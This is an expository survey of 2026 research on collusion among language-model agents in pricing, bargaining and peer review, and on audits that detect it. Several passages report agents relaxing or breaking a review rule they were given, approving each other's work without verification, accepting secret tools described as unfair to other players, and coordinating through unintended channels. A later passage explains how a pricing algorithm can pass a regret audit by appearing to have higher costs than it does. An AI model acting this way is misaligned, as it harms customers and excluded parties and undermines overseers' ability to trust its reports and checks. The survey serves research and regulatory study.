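Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee (2026) studied this case in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using a four-seller version of the market from Fish and colleagues. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Sustaining the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to the competitive price would require a discount factor δ of about 0.56, compared with 0.4 for two sellers.

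Lee used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning set to the lowest available level: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5-nano. Each combination of sellers played 20 runs of 200 periods without communicating. The profit gain again runs from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly):

| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
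|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

A low profit gain can result from prices that are too high as well as from competition. In 14 of their 20 runs, the GPT sellers drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that most customers bought nothing. In four runs, the Gemini sellers stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, these agents called the result a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it was bad for both them and their customers.

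Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the differences between individual mixed markets and the corresponding same-model markets were also not statistically reliable after allowing for the number of comparisons. The clearest reduction in collusion was in markets with one seller of each model. Lee summarises a similar result from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Prices tended to end up higher when Gemini was in the market, which Lee attributes to Gemini's high opening price and the few changes it made after about 30 periods.

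The model that kept prices high often earned less than its rivals. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Its lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the order was the same in a market with one seller of each model, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

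Fish and colleagues had found something similar when they gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions. The agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes a larger model leading on price while a smaller one follows. A competition authority looking for the firm that led prices up might therefore find one that gained relatively little.

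These differences in profit last because the leader rarely retaliates. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini seller that was newly undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. This makes it hard to argue that the threat of punishment kept prices high. The sellers may instead have stopped adjusting their prices while those prices happened to be high.

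### When sellers share one model

In Cao and Hu's theoretical model, sellers use the same language model, and their matching behavior can last without punishment. The payoffs in Lee's market show how this can happen. Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. If one seller alone cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34, while the others earn 0.08. But if all four follow the same model, which recommends 1.50 to everyone, each earns 0.12.

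A company that supplies the model and adjusts it to raise its customers' average profits would therefore learn to recommend high prices. It would never observe the 0.34, because its customers always change their prices together. Unlike a trigger strategy, this can keep prices high even if the sellers ignore future profits and can't see each other's prices.

A seller can earn more by ignoring the recommendation and charging 1.50, so the high price lasts only while sellers follow the model without checking whether a different price would earn them more. If they never discover this, they harm customers without cooperating. RealPage similarly recommended rents to competing landlords.

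How closely copies of a model match each other depends on the model. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, whichever models they faced, while DeepSeek's and GPT's opening prices varied widely. Gemini and Claude also earned the most in same-model markets. But sharing a model can't fully explain the high profits, because the highest came from markets where Gemini and Claude competed with each other.

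### Agents that approve each other's work

Companies are also beginning to have agents check each other's work. In an experiment at Anthropic, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, while a separate agent made the final decisions. If reviewers in such a system approve work they haven't properly checked, the mistakes they miss can harm whoever relies on that work.

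*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) presents a game designed to study collusion between language-model agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which builds on that game, reports that pairs of agents broke the review rule together in 94% of runs across ten models. In some runs the agents openly agreed to break the rule, and in others one agent privately decided to relax it.

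In Cahyono's version, each agent checks a piece of code for bugs and then accepts or rejects its partner's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. Logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. A correct judgment of the partner's work earns 10 points, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

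Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, each from a pair that had already accepted each other's work twice. Every experiment then continued from the same histories with one thing changed. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
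| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received the reward never colluded, but most pairs that had learned to accept without verifying kept doing so after the reward stopped. Deducting 10 points for each unverified acceptance, without explaining why, also had little effect.

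A new partner ended mutual acceptance only if the reward had stopped. The newcomer then rejected everything, but the remaining agent still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the newcomer's work in the three models. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. When the newcomer was a different model, mutual acceptance still re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Changing partners had a much more consistent effect on the Q-learning pricing programs.

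After the reward stopped, wiping both memories ended collusion in all three models, but deleting only part of the record did not reliably end it. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, Gemini pairs stopped in 45% of episodes, and DeepSeek pairs continued in every episode. Deleting private reflections made little difference in any model.

The behavior looks more like a learned habit than an exchange of favours. An agent playing tit-for-tat would have stopped accepting its new partner's work after the first rejection. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were stricter with a newcomer than with their former partner, but they still accepted more than half of the newcomer's work. Accepting also usually earned the agents more, so they did not have to give up a gain to do it.

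How much harm the agents did is also debatable. If they followed the rule, they couldn't approve anything, so accepting a good summary may have been sensible. When Cahyono removed the character limit and planted faulty work, agents that had colluded accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they could still review properly once they had the evidence. More troubling, they kept relaxing the rule after they had nothing to gain from doing so.

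If agents that divide a budget behave like those in Cahyono's game, replacing A would not necessarily help D and E, because B and C would remember the arrangement and A's replacement could learn it from them. But collusion among A, B and C might be easier to disrupt, because A can gain 198 hours by accepting D's bribe, and the agents in Cahyono's game had no comparable reason to defect.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

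An agent may also be able to join a coalition before it has any history with its partner. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents tools that would give them and one chosen partner an advantage over two other players. They told the agents that the advantage was secret and unfair to the others. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

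Zeng and Rudzicz made these offers in two games. One was a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's claims. In the other, players collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river. Ten of twelve models accepted the two tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

Both of these models often accepted the same tools when the tools were not labelled unfair. Qwen accepted one tool 58% of the time and the other 90%, while Claude accepted them 100% and 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Refusing an offer labelled unfair is therefore weak evidence that an agent would refuse to join a coalition, because anyone proposing one would probably leave out the label.

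Zeng and Rudzicz also offered useful tools that were available to everyone. Qwen accepted these every time, so its refusals under the original wording distinguished unfair tools from fair ones. Claude refused the fair tools too, so its refusal of the unfair ones may have come partly from a general reluctance to accept offers presented in that way.

The agents' instructions also affected how often they accepted the tools. Without the instruction to maximise its survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of one tool fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the other. Wording that raised ethical concerns about using the tools reduced acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%.

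Agents willing to join a coalition didn't always form one. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of one tool, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of these offers led to a coalition.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open models play with the tools. In the card game, one tool reduced the rate at which alliance members challenged other players' claims from 98% to 31%, and the members' average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. In the apple game, the players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring. The tools can therefore harm those left out, but the larger models did not play these games. The outsiders also did not offer any member a bribe to leave, so the results don't show how stable such alliances would be.

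### How much depends on prompts and simple games

The instructions researchers choose have a large effect on collusion, which invites the objection that the instructions produce it. Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the highest bidder paid its bid. Competition should drive both bids up to that value. When the instructions emphasised that lower bids make winning more profitable, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value on average. When they emphasised that higher bids win more auctions, the collusion almost disappeared and each bidder earned 0.6%.

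Changing the wording of instructions also affects pricing agents, but their prices often stay high. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5 charged more than the competitive price in every round under one set of instructions. A more competitive framing curbed its most collusive episodes but left its usual prices largely unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds under both framings. Llama-3.1 8B, by contrast, fell into a destructive price war under the competitive framing, pricing below cost for most of its runs.

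Fish and colleagues also told GPT-4 that it is always better to receive profit sooner than later. Theory predicts lower prices if this makes the agents less patient, but the average stayed at 1.69. The agents wrote about price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future. High prices also don't seem to be specific to GPT-4. In February 2026, they repeated the original experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, and found an average price of 1.79.

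These results show that agents can collude without researchers asking them to. They don't show how often collusion would occur in real markets, which would depend on which models firms buy and what instructions they give them. A shopkeeper who wants to compete fairly could unintentionally write instructions that raise prices. Asking the model about this risk might not reveal it, since GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a user to collude.

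The simplicity of the games is a more serious problem. Costs and demand stay nearly constant, no new seller enters, and the agents have little to do except choose a price or a quantity. Cahyono tried to study lasting collusion in two market games but found that new agents didn't start out competing, so it was impossible to tell whether later high prices reflected lasting collusion or agents that had never changed their behavior.

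More realistic settings could still make collusion easier, for example by giving agents more ways to communicate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used these to collude. Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI researchers revealed in an August talk that their agents had used unintended channels to coordinate an attack on another company. Those agents were not bargaining over a resource, however.

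## Experiments that vary patience and information, or compare agents with people

Most experiments on collusion give every agent the same patience and the same information about the others. Agents set up by different firms or departments will rarely match so closely. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues made one of two sellers less patient or gave it less information. Prices fell in both cases but stayed above the competitive level.

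### One impatient seller, or one that sees less

Keppo and colleagues begin with a model of two sellers that sustain a high price by threatening permanent punishment. Each seller's δ must be at least (d − c)/(d − p), as in the shared-processor example, so the high price lasts only if the less patient seller meets this threshold.

The second prediction concerns information. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, a seller keeps to the high price only if

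δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − c + ρ(c − p)).

In the market from Calvano and colleagues, the discount factor δ needed to sustain collusion is about 0.40 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.57 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. So a seller has a stronger incentive to undercut when its rival is poorly informed, regardless of how well informed the seller is.

To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues had copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, set prices in that same market. The prompt gave each seller a δ of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic, meaning only the current round counts). Sellers saw their own prices, sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and usually their rivals' prices too. In the unequal-data condition, one of two patient sellers didn't see its rival's prices. A run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100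 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

These are the averages over ten runs per condition:

| Sellers | Price | Rise over the two-seller competitive price | Rise over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient, unequal model size | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
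| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Both predictions are right about the direction, but the first predicts too low a price. In theory, a myopic seller (δ = 0) can't sustain any price above 1.47. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the myopic seller charged about 1.60 and its patient rival 1.65. Part of this is an ordinary response to a high-priced competitor, since the most profitable price for a single round against 1.65 is about 1.55. At these prices, the myopic seller earned about 13% more than the patient one. In Lee's markets, sellers also often profited by undercutting the one that kept prices high.

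When only one seller could see its rival's prices, the uninformed seller settled at 1.60 and stayed there. The informed seller tried a higher price, got no response and then undercut its rival at 1.55, close to the 1.53 that would have earned it the most in one round. This roughly matches the second prediction, about a seller with a poorly informed rival. The uninformed seller apparently didn't work out that its rival had cut its price, though it could have done so from its own sales. Demand in this market has no random variation, so as long as the uninformed seller kept its own price at 1.60, any drop in its sales meant that the rival had cut its price.

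In every condition, at least one seller could see its rival's prices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information overall.

Ten runs are enough to establish the main differences for this model and prompt. The average price was 0.18 lower when one seller was myopic, while the standard deviation between runs was less than 0.03. More runs would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether another model behaves the same way.

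Keppo and colleagues checked this with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, and found an effect in the same direction. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% when one was myopic and 42% when they had unequal data. But the patient pair's price of 2.31 was far above the monopoly price of 1.92, and they lost so many customers that they earned only about 7% more than under competition. The pair with one myopic seller charged 2.00 and earned almost as much as a monopolist would. The difference in patience therefore lowered prices but raised the sellers' profits, so a smaller price rise doesn't always mean less successful collusion.

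### More sellers, and sellers of different kinds

Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, collusion still weakens beyond three sellers, but five sellers' prices remain far from competitive (see the table's last column). The 15% for five sellers is probably too low, because their prices never settled and in such cases the researchers recorded only the lowest price.

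Three sellers did best, charging 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of three. They may have settled on that price because it is a round number.

Five sellers probably did worse because they had trouble finding a common price without being able to talk. Impatience can't explain it, because a discount factor δ of about 0.62 would be enough for five sellers to sustain the monopoly price by threatening permanent competition, and these sellers had been told theirs was 0.95. As the number of sellers grew, the reasons they wrote down became more defensive, with frequent mentions of being undercut.

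Unequal model size didn't break collusion. When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter version, the price was almost the same as between two large models, though it took an average of 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. This fits the theory, since both sellers had the same stated δ and saw each other's prices. The larger model also gave the smaller one a price to follow. In the run described in detail, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one made 83 changes and gradually moved towards the larger model's price. The larger model then charged slightly less than the smaller one, so it probably earned more in this run. However, both models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and may have shared habits that two unrelated models of different sizes wouldn't.

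Prices never settled when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate, and suggest that regulators encourage a variety of algorithms. But each Q-learning program had been trained against another Q-learner, so the language model was also a new partner. Calvano and colleagues saw most of the profit gain disappear when they paired trained Q-learners with Q-learners they hadn't trained against, so the change of partner may matter as much as the difference in algorithm.

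None of these experiments forced a seller to cut its price to see whether the other would retaliate. Keppo and colleagues say that they don't identify how the agents coordinate. The results show which differences lower prices, but not whether they do so by weakening the threat of retaliation.

### What a lasting partner adds

Agents that keep meeting the same partner can punish it, but they also learn from the same experience. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Four agents set prices in two-seller markets. In half of the runs, each agent kept one partner throughout. In the other half, the researchers reshuffled partners at random intervals averaging 50 rounds. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could exchange messages. Each agent had a small language model attached,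 but a Q-learning table effectively set the price.

Over all of training, keeping the same partner raised the profit gain by 27 percentage points. The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs, and Arslan and colleagues had preregistered the test.

The effect of a lasting partner was at least as strong when agents couldn't see their rival's prices. Agents with a lasting partner then had an average profit gain of 53%, compared with 23% for reshuffled agents. In the runs without messages, agents with hidden prices couldn't detect a price cut, so they couldn't punish one. In most of the tests on lasting pairs with hidden prices, a price cut would have raised an agent's profit immediately, and its rival wouldn't have responded. The agents hadn't learned this, so their high prices were spurious collusion.

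By the end of training, the difference had grown to 52 points where prices were hidden and fallen to 15 points where they were visible, a gap that could have been due to chance. Punishment should matter most in the visible markets, but the test for it was inconclusive. A rival that cuts its price after being undercut may be choosing its most profitable price rather than punishing, and such responses accounted for a third to a half of the apparent retaliation in most of the visible conditions.

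Arslan and colleagues think the agents' estimates drift upwards together, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling, although only about half of the predictions they made from that explanation came true. In another experiment with plain Q-learners, one permanent partner raised the profit gain by 23 points compared with reshuffling, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 5. Dealing with a single partner may matter more than how long the relationship lasts. If so, this effect would be weaker among the five agents at the Monday meeting than between two sellers.

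The researchers also tested language models that set prices themselves. When the prompt left out the rival's price, two versions of Qwen2.5 earned much more with a lasting partner than when they changed partners every round. When the prompt included the price, the results for the smaller version were inconsistent. Models from two other families charged high prices whether or not their partners changed. Changing partners also reduced cooperation in CoopEval.

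### Bargaining over a contract

Patience also matters when two parties negotiate and delay reduces their payoffs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. A seller and a buyer took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). Each knew the other's δ, and either could go first.

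Patience shifted the division in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. With a δ of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer's predicted share of the gains was about 13%, but the buyer received 40%. With the values reversed, the predicted share was 91% and the buyer received 71%. Going first made almost no difference to the division.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. However, the four factors in that calculation, which don't include the company that built the model, explain only 15% of the total variation. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, buyers running on Alibaba's models received 70% on average, and those running on OpenAI's received 40%. That gap is about as large as the gap between the two patience settings above.

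The agents didn't change strategy as predicted. A buyer facing high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, and theory predicts that impatient buyers will do this most. The agents had some grasp of this. By the researchers' coding, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones 14% of the time, while low-demand buyers, who had no reason to misrepresent their demand, almost never did. But impatient buyers pretended the least. Sellers that went first typically asked for about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of proposing terms that would have made the buyer reveal its demand. Negotiations took three rounds on average, compared with a predicted 1.25.

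So an agent can respond to patience in roughly the right direction without using the strategy that produces the theoretical result. These negotiations also ended with a single contract, and therefore can't show whether patient agents would keep to an arrangement.

### People and language models in the same game

Compressed divisions like these resemble the equal shares that people often choose. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents directly. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what most of the colours were worth to them, and each group had nine turns to propose trades. The 216 human participants kept their gains as money. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs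 written for this game that update their estimates of what the other players value.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People tended to request about as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, sometimes several times as many, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Trades went through quickly, but agents that had committed their chips early often couldn't take a better offer later. The Bayesian agents made selfish offers, which the others frequently refused, but still earned the most, up to 80% of the possible gain.

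Everyone can check that a trade swaps equal numbers of chips, as they can check that a budget is split evenly. But such a trade doesn't divide the value equally, because each player values the colours differently. People also offered these trades to strangers with whom they had no reputation to protect.

Qian and colleagues never mixed people and agents, so their results don't show how much GPT-4o would lose by being generous to a tougher bargainer. They also didn't allow messages or study lasting relationships, and the two language models they compared, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. Gemini did clearly worse than people. The similar totals are still a useful warning for anyone who audits a shared resource, because a company that looked only at how much work its 300 hours produced could miss that one department's agent keeps giving its hours away.

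### Being told to be patient and acting patiently

Keppo and colleagues, like Liang and Xu, set an agent's patience by writing a number in its prompt. The agent could respond because it gives future payoffs the stated weight, or because words such as "long-term" make it more accommodating. One patient seller in Keppo and colleagues' experiment wrote that its discount factor "stresses future gains", but that explanation doesn't show which of these happened.

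GPT-5-mini's behavior suggests that the wording of a prompt can affect prices more than the payoffs do. Two sellers with a stated δ of 0 charged about 1.05 for a product that cost them 1. Against a rival charging that price, a seller maximising its current profit would have charged about 1.33 and earned more than three times as much. The sellers seem to have interpreted the instruction to ignore the future as an instruction to compete as hard as possible. When Keppo and colleagues told patient sellers to avoid collusion, leaving their δ at 0.95, they charged almost the same price as the sellers with a δ of 0.

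Without such instructions, language models may have no stable level of patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the standard way to measure patience, in which the subject makes many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. These choices show how quickly the value of a reward falls with delay. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 compared the delays first and considered the amounts only if the delays were equal. Its estimated discount rate was close to 200% a year, which makes a dollar next year worth about 33 cents today, and the rate varied with the language of the prompt. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested was less patient than people.

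Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, made choices that don't fit consistent discounting. If an agent's choices fit no discount function, there is no δ to put into the formulas. The measured values may also reflect human patience rather than the model's own. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model said it had based its answers on typical human impatience and had no preference of its own.

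Choices in repeated games are more relevant to collusion, but the evidence from them is mixed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that most models, and reasoning models in particular, cooperated more in a game of repeated donations when their stated discount factor was higher. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* varied the chance that the game would end after each round. As this chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less likely to return to cooperation after a defection, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving and, at 75%, always cooperated. Both models identified the future as less important, but only Gemini changed its play accordingly. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that the chance of another round had little effect on cooperation in repeated play. When partners changed and agents relied on records, a lower chance went with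 more cooperation.

A better test would vary the payoffs as well as the stated δ. In the processor example, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.5 if deviating yields 5, and at least 0.33 if it yields 4. If agents weigh future payoffs, the stated δ at which restraint becomes common should shift by about the same amount. Multiplying every payoff by ten shouldn't shift it at all. Han and colleagues found that such scaling changes cooperation, which suggests that many models would fail this part of the test.

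An operator can't assume that its agent will do best if the prompt gives the true δ. Liang and Xu compared the δ stated in the prompt with the operator's actual cost of delay. When the actual δ was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, if the prompt also gave 0.9. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower number, although seeming patient should help in two-party bargaining. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, so some of these gains may be luck. When the actual δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9.

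### Patience when agents vote

Several predictions about patience and information remain untested with language-model agents. No experiment covered here let agents of unequal patience trade early turns for later ones, or tested whether noisy signals make fast agents worse at colluding than slow ones.

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, both sides had to agree, and the more patient side did better. Kawamori's result implies that more patient players do worse when a majority is enough. No experiment described here tests this with people or language models, which is the most important gap in the evidence for agents that divide a budget.

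Small differences in patience would be hard to study, since the predicted shares for δs of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by little more than one percentage point. Suppose instead that three agents have δs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a fair lottery picks the proposer. In theory, the most patient agent can expect about 72% of the budget if all three must agree and about 30% if two votes are enough. Experimenters could run the same three agents under both rules. Even if the agents pulled every division towards equal shares, as Liang and Xu's did, the predicted 42-point gap should still leave a visible difference. If no difference appeared, a department would have little reason to adjust its agent's stated patience to the voting rule.

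## Detecting collusion from what agents do

Collusive and innocent agents can leave the same record. If agents A, B and C divide the hours on a shared resource among themselves every Monday, an auditor can see that agents D and E get none, but not why. Tests for collusion differ in the data they need and in which innocent explanations they can rule out.

### The same trio again and again

Under the competitive benchmark, a proposer picks two of the other four agents at random. There are six possible pairs, so when A proposes, it picks B and C one time in six. If A, B or C proposes in each of five rounds, the chance that the three form the coalition every time is (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776.

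That figure applies only if the auditor suspected this trio before looking at the record. If the auditor first noticed the trio in the record, the first round isn't evidence of collusion, because some trio had to form. The chance is then (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296, and a company with 1,000 such groups is slightly more likely than not to find at least one such trio by coincidence.

Even a tiny probability rules out only random choice, not competition. Competing proposers seek votes from the agents that will accept the fewest hours, and D and E may require more, for instance because they are more patient. Suppose a failed vote halves the value of the hours to A, B and C, which have urgent deadlines, but reduces it by only a tenth for D and E. With stationary strategies, A, B and C each accept about 35 hours for their votes, while D and E each require about 42. The trio then forms whenever one of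 its members proposes, even though no agent is rewarding or punishing another.

The rounds that D and E lead are more informative. If the agents are competing, D gets two votes by offering 35 hours for each, keeps about 231 and averages 46 hours a week. If the trio is colluding, it votes down whatever D proposes. A weekly total of zero for D could therefore mean collusion, but it could also mean that D makes hopeless proposals. The rejected proposals show which explanation is right. If A turns down 298 hours when 35 should be enough, a low offer can't explain the refusal.

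### Bids that don't fit competition

Screens for bid rotation have the same weakness. If four firms have equal chances of winning each tender, they will win eight tenders in strict rotation about once in 2,700 times. But a firm that has just won a contract may have no spare capacity and bid high until it finishes the work, so competing firms could take turns winning without colluding.

Chassang and colleagues (2022) used bids to test for collusion in procurement auctions, where firms compete to supply a buyer. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that the test relies on conditions that competitive firms' bids must satisfy. One way to apply it is to calculate what a firm would have earned if it had changed all its bids by the same proportion.

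Suppose the lowest bid wins, and a firm wins 20% of tenders but would have won 40% by bidding 2% less each time. The lower bids would have earned it more unless its costs were at least 96% of its original bids. If its costs were clearly below that, and it could have predicted how often the lower bids would win, competition doesn't explain its bids.

This test requires every firm's bids and the auction rules, which together show who would have won at a different price. It also requires some limit on what the firms' costs could be. In a vote, the auditor would have to know which smaller offers B and C would have accepted, and a record of successful proposals doesn't show that.

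### Forcing a deviation

Successful collusion prevents agents from defecting, but an auditor with access to the agents can force one to defect and observe how the others respond. Calvano and colleagues did this by forcing a pricing program to cut its price. At the Monday meeting, the auditor could make A accept D's bribe once and see whether B and C then exclude A.

One trial would prove little, because a proposer that chooses at random leaves A out half the time, so B and C would leave it out of five proposals in a row by chance in one of every 32 trials. But an auditor can save the agents' state and restart them from the same point to run more trials, as Cahyono did with agents that approved each other's work. The probability of this happening by chance in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,000.

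The auditor would also need a comparison, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing programs reacted to a forced price rise much as they did to a cut. For example, the auditor could make A offer B and C a few extra hours. If B and C exclude A after that too, they are probably reacting to any change and not specifically to betrayal.

Trials cannot cover every situation, however. Hartline and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms respond to so many inputs that a regulator can test only a small fraction of them. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. Reading the code instead would reveal little about an algorithm based on a neural network.

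### Measuring the gains that agents pass up

Colluders pass up an immediate gain, and an auditor can try to measure that gain without forcing an agent to deviate. In the market from Calvano and colleagues, when two sellers both charge 1.93, either could earn 7.5 more per 100 potential customers by charging 1.66 instead. This forgone gain is the seller's regret for that round. Neither seller has any regret when both charge the competitive price.

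Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators require every pricing algorithm to pass a test of what they call calibrated regret:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the price charged in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and T is the number of rounds. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example by charging 1.66 whenever the seller charged 1.93. A competitive seller may make mistakes while it learns, but its regret should approach zero as T grows.

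A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which colluders pass this test. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller instead charges 0.66. The first can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less, and charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

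On these assumptions, the first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, and the best single price would have earned it 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191, so it has calibrated regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker test can fail even without such private information. In the paper's example, one seller manipulates the other's learning algorithm, both charge more than the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds, and both pass.

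For each seller, the auditor needs that seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities with which it chose among possible prices, but not its rivals' records. If a seller charged 1.66 in a random tenth of rounds, the auditor can count each of those rounds ten times to estimate what the seller would have earned by always charging 1.66.

The 2024 version of the audit requires a seller to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. The refined version drops this requirement and instead makes the assumption least favorable to the seller that the data allow. If a seller sold 60 units at a price of 8 and never tried 9, the auditor assumes that it could have sold 60 at 9 as well. A competitive seller may therefore fail the audit if it experiments too little.

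### What a regret audit can miss

A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. In the market from Calvano and colleagues, the product costs 1 to supply. If it cost about 1.54, charging 1.93 would be a seller's best choice when its rival charged the same. An auditor that accepted costs of up to 1.54 would therefore find no regret. Hartline and colleagues saw this in simulations of Q-learning programs, which failed the audit when the range of permitted costs was narrow and passed when it extended far above the true cost. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in each market.

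The audit also needs a lot of data. Hartline and colleagues consider it best suited to online markets with frequent transactions. Five agents that meet every Monday produce only 52 rounds a year.

Sellers that choose bad prices also fail, including spurious colluders that never learned undercutting would raise their profits. Hartline and colleagues accept this because firms use pricing algorithms to raise profits and can easily obtain ones that do this well. Customers pay too much either way, so the argument is reasonable for a rule about which software firms may use, but it would be much less convincing as proof that a firm intended to collude.

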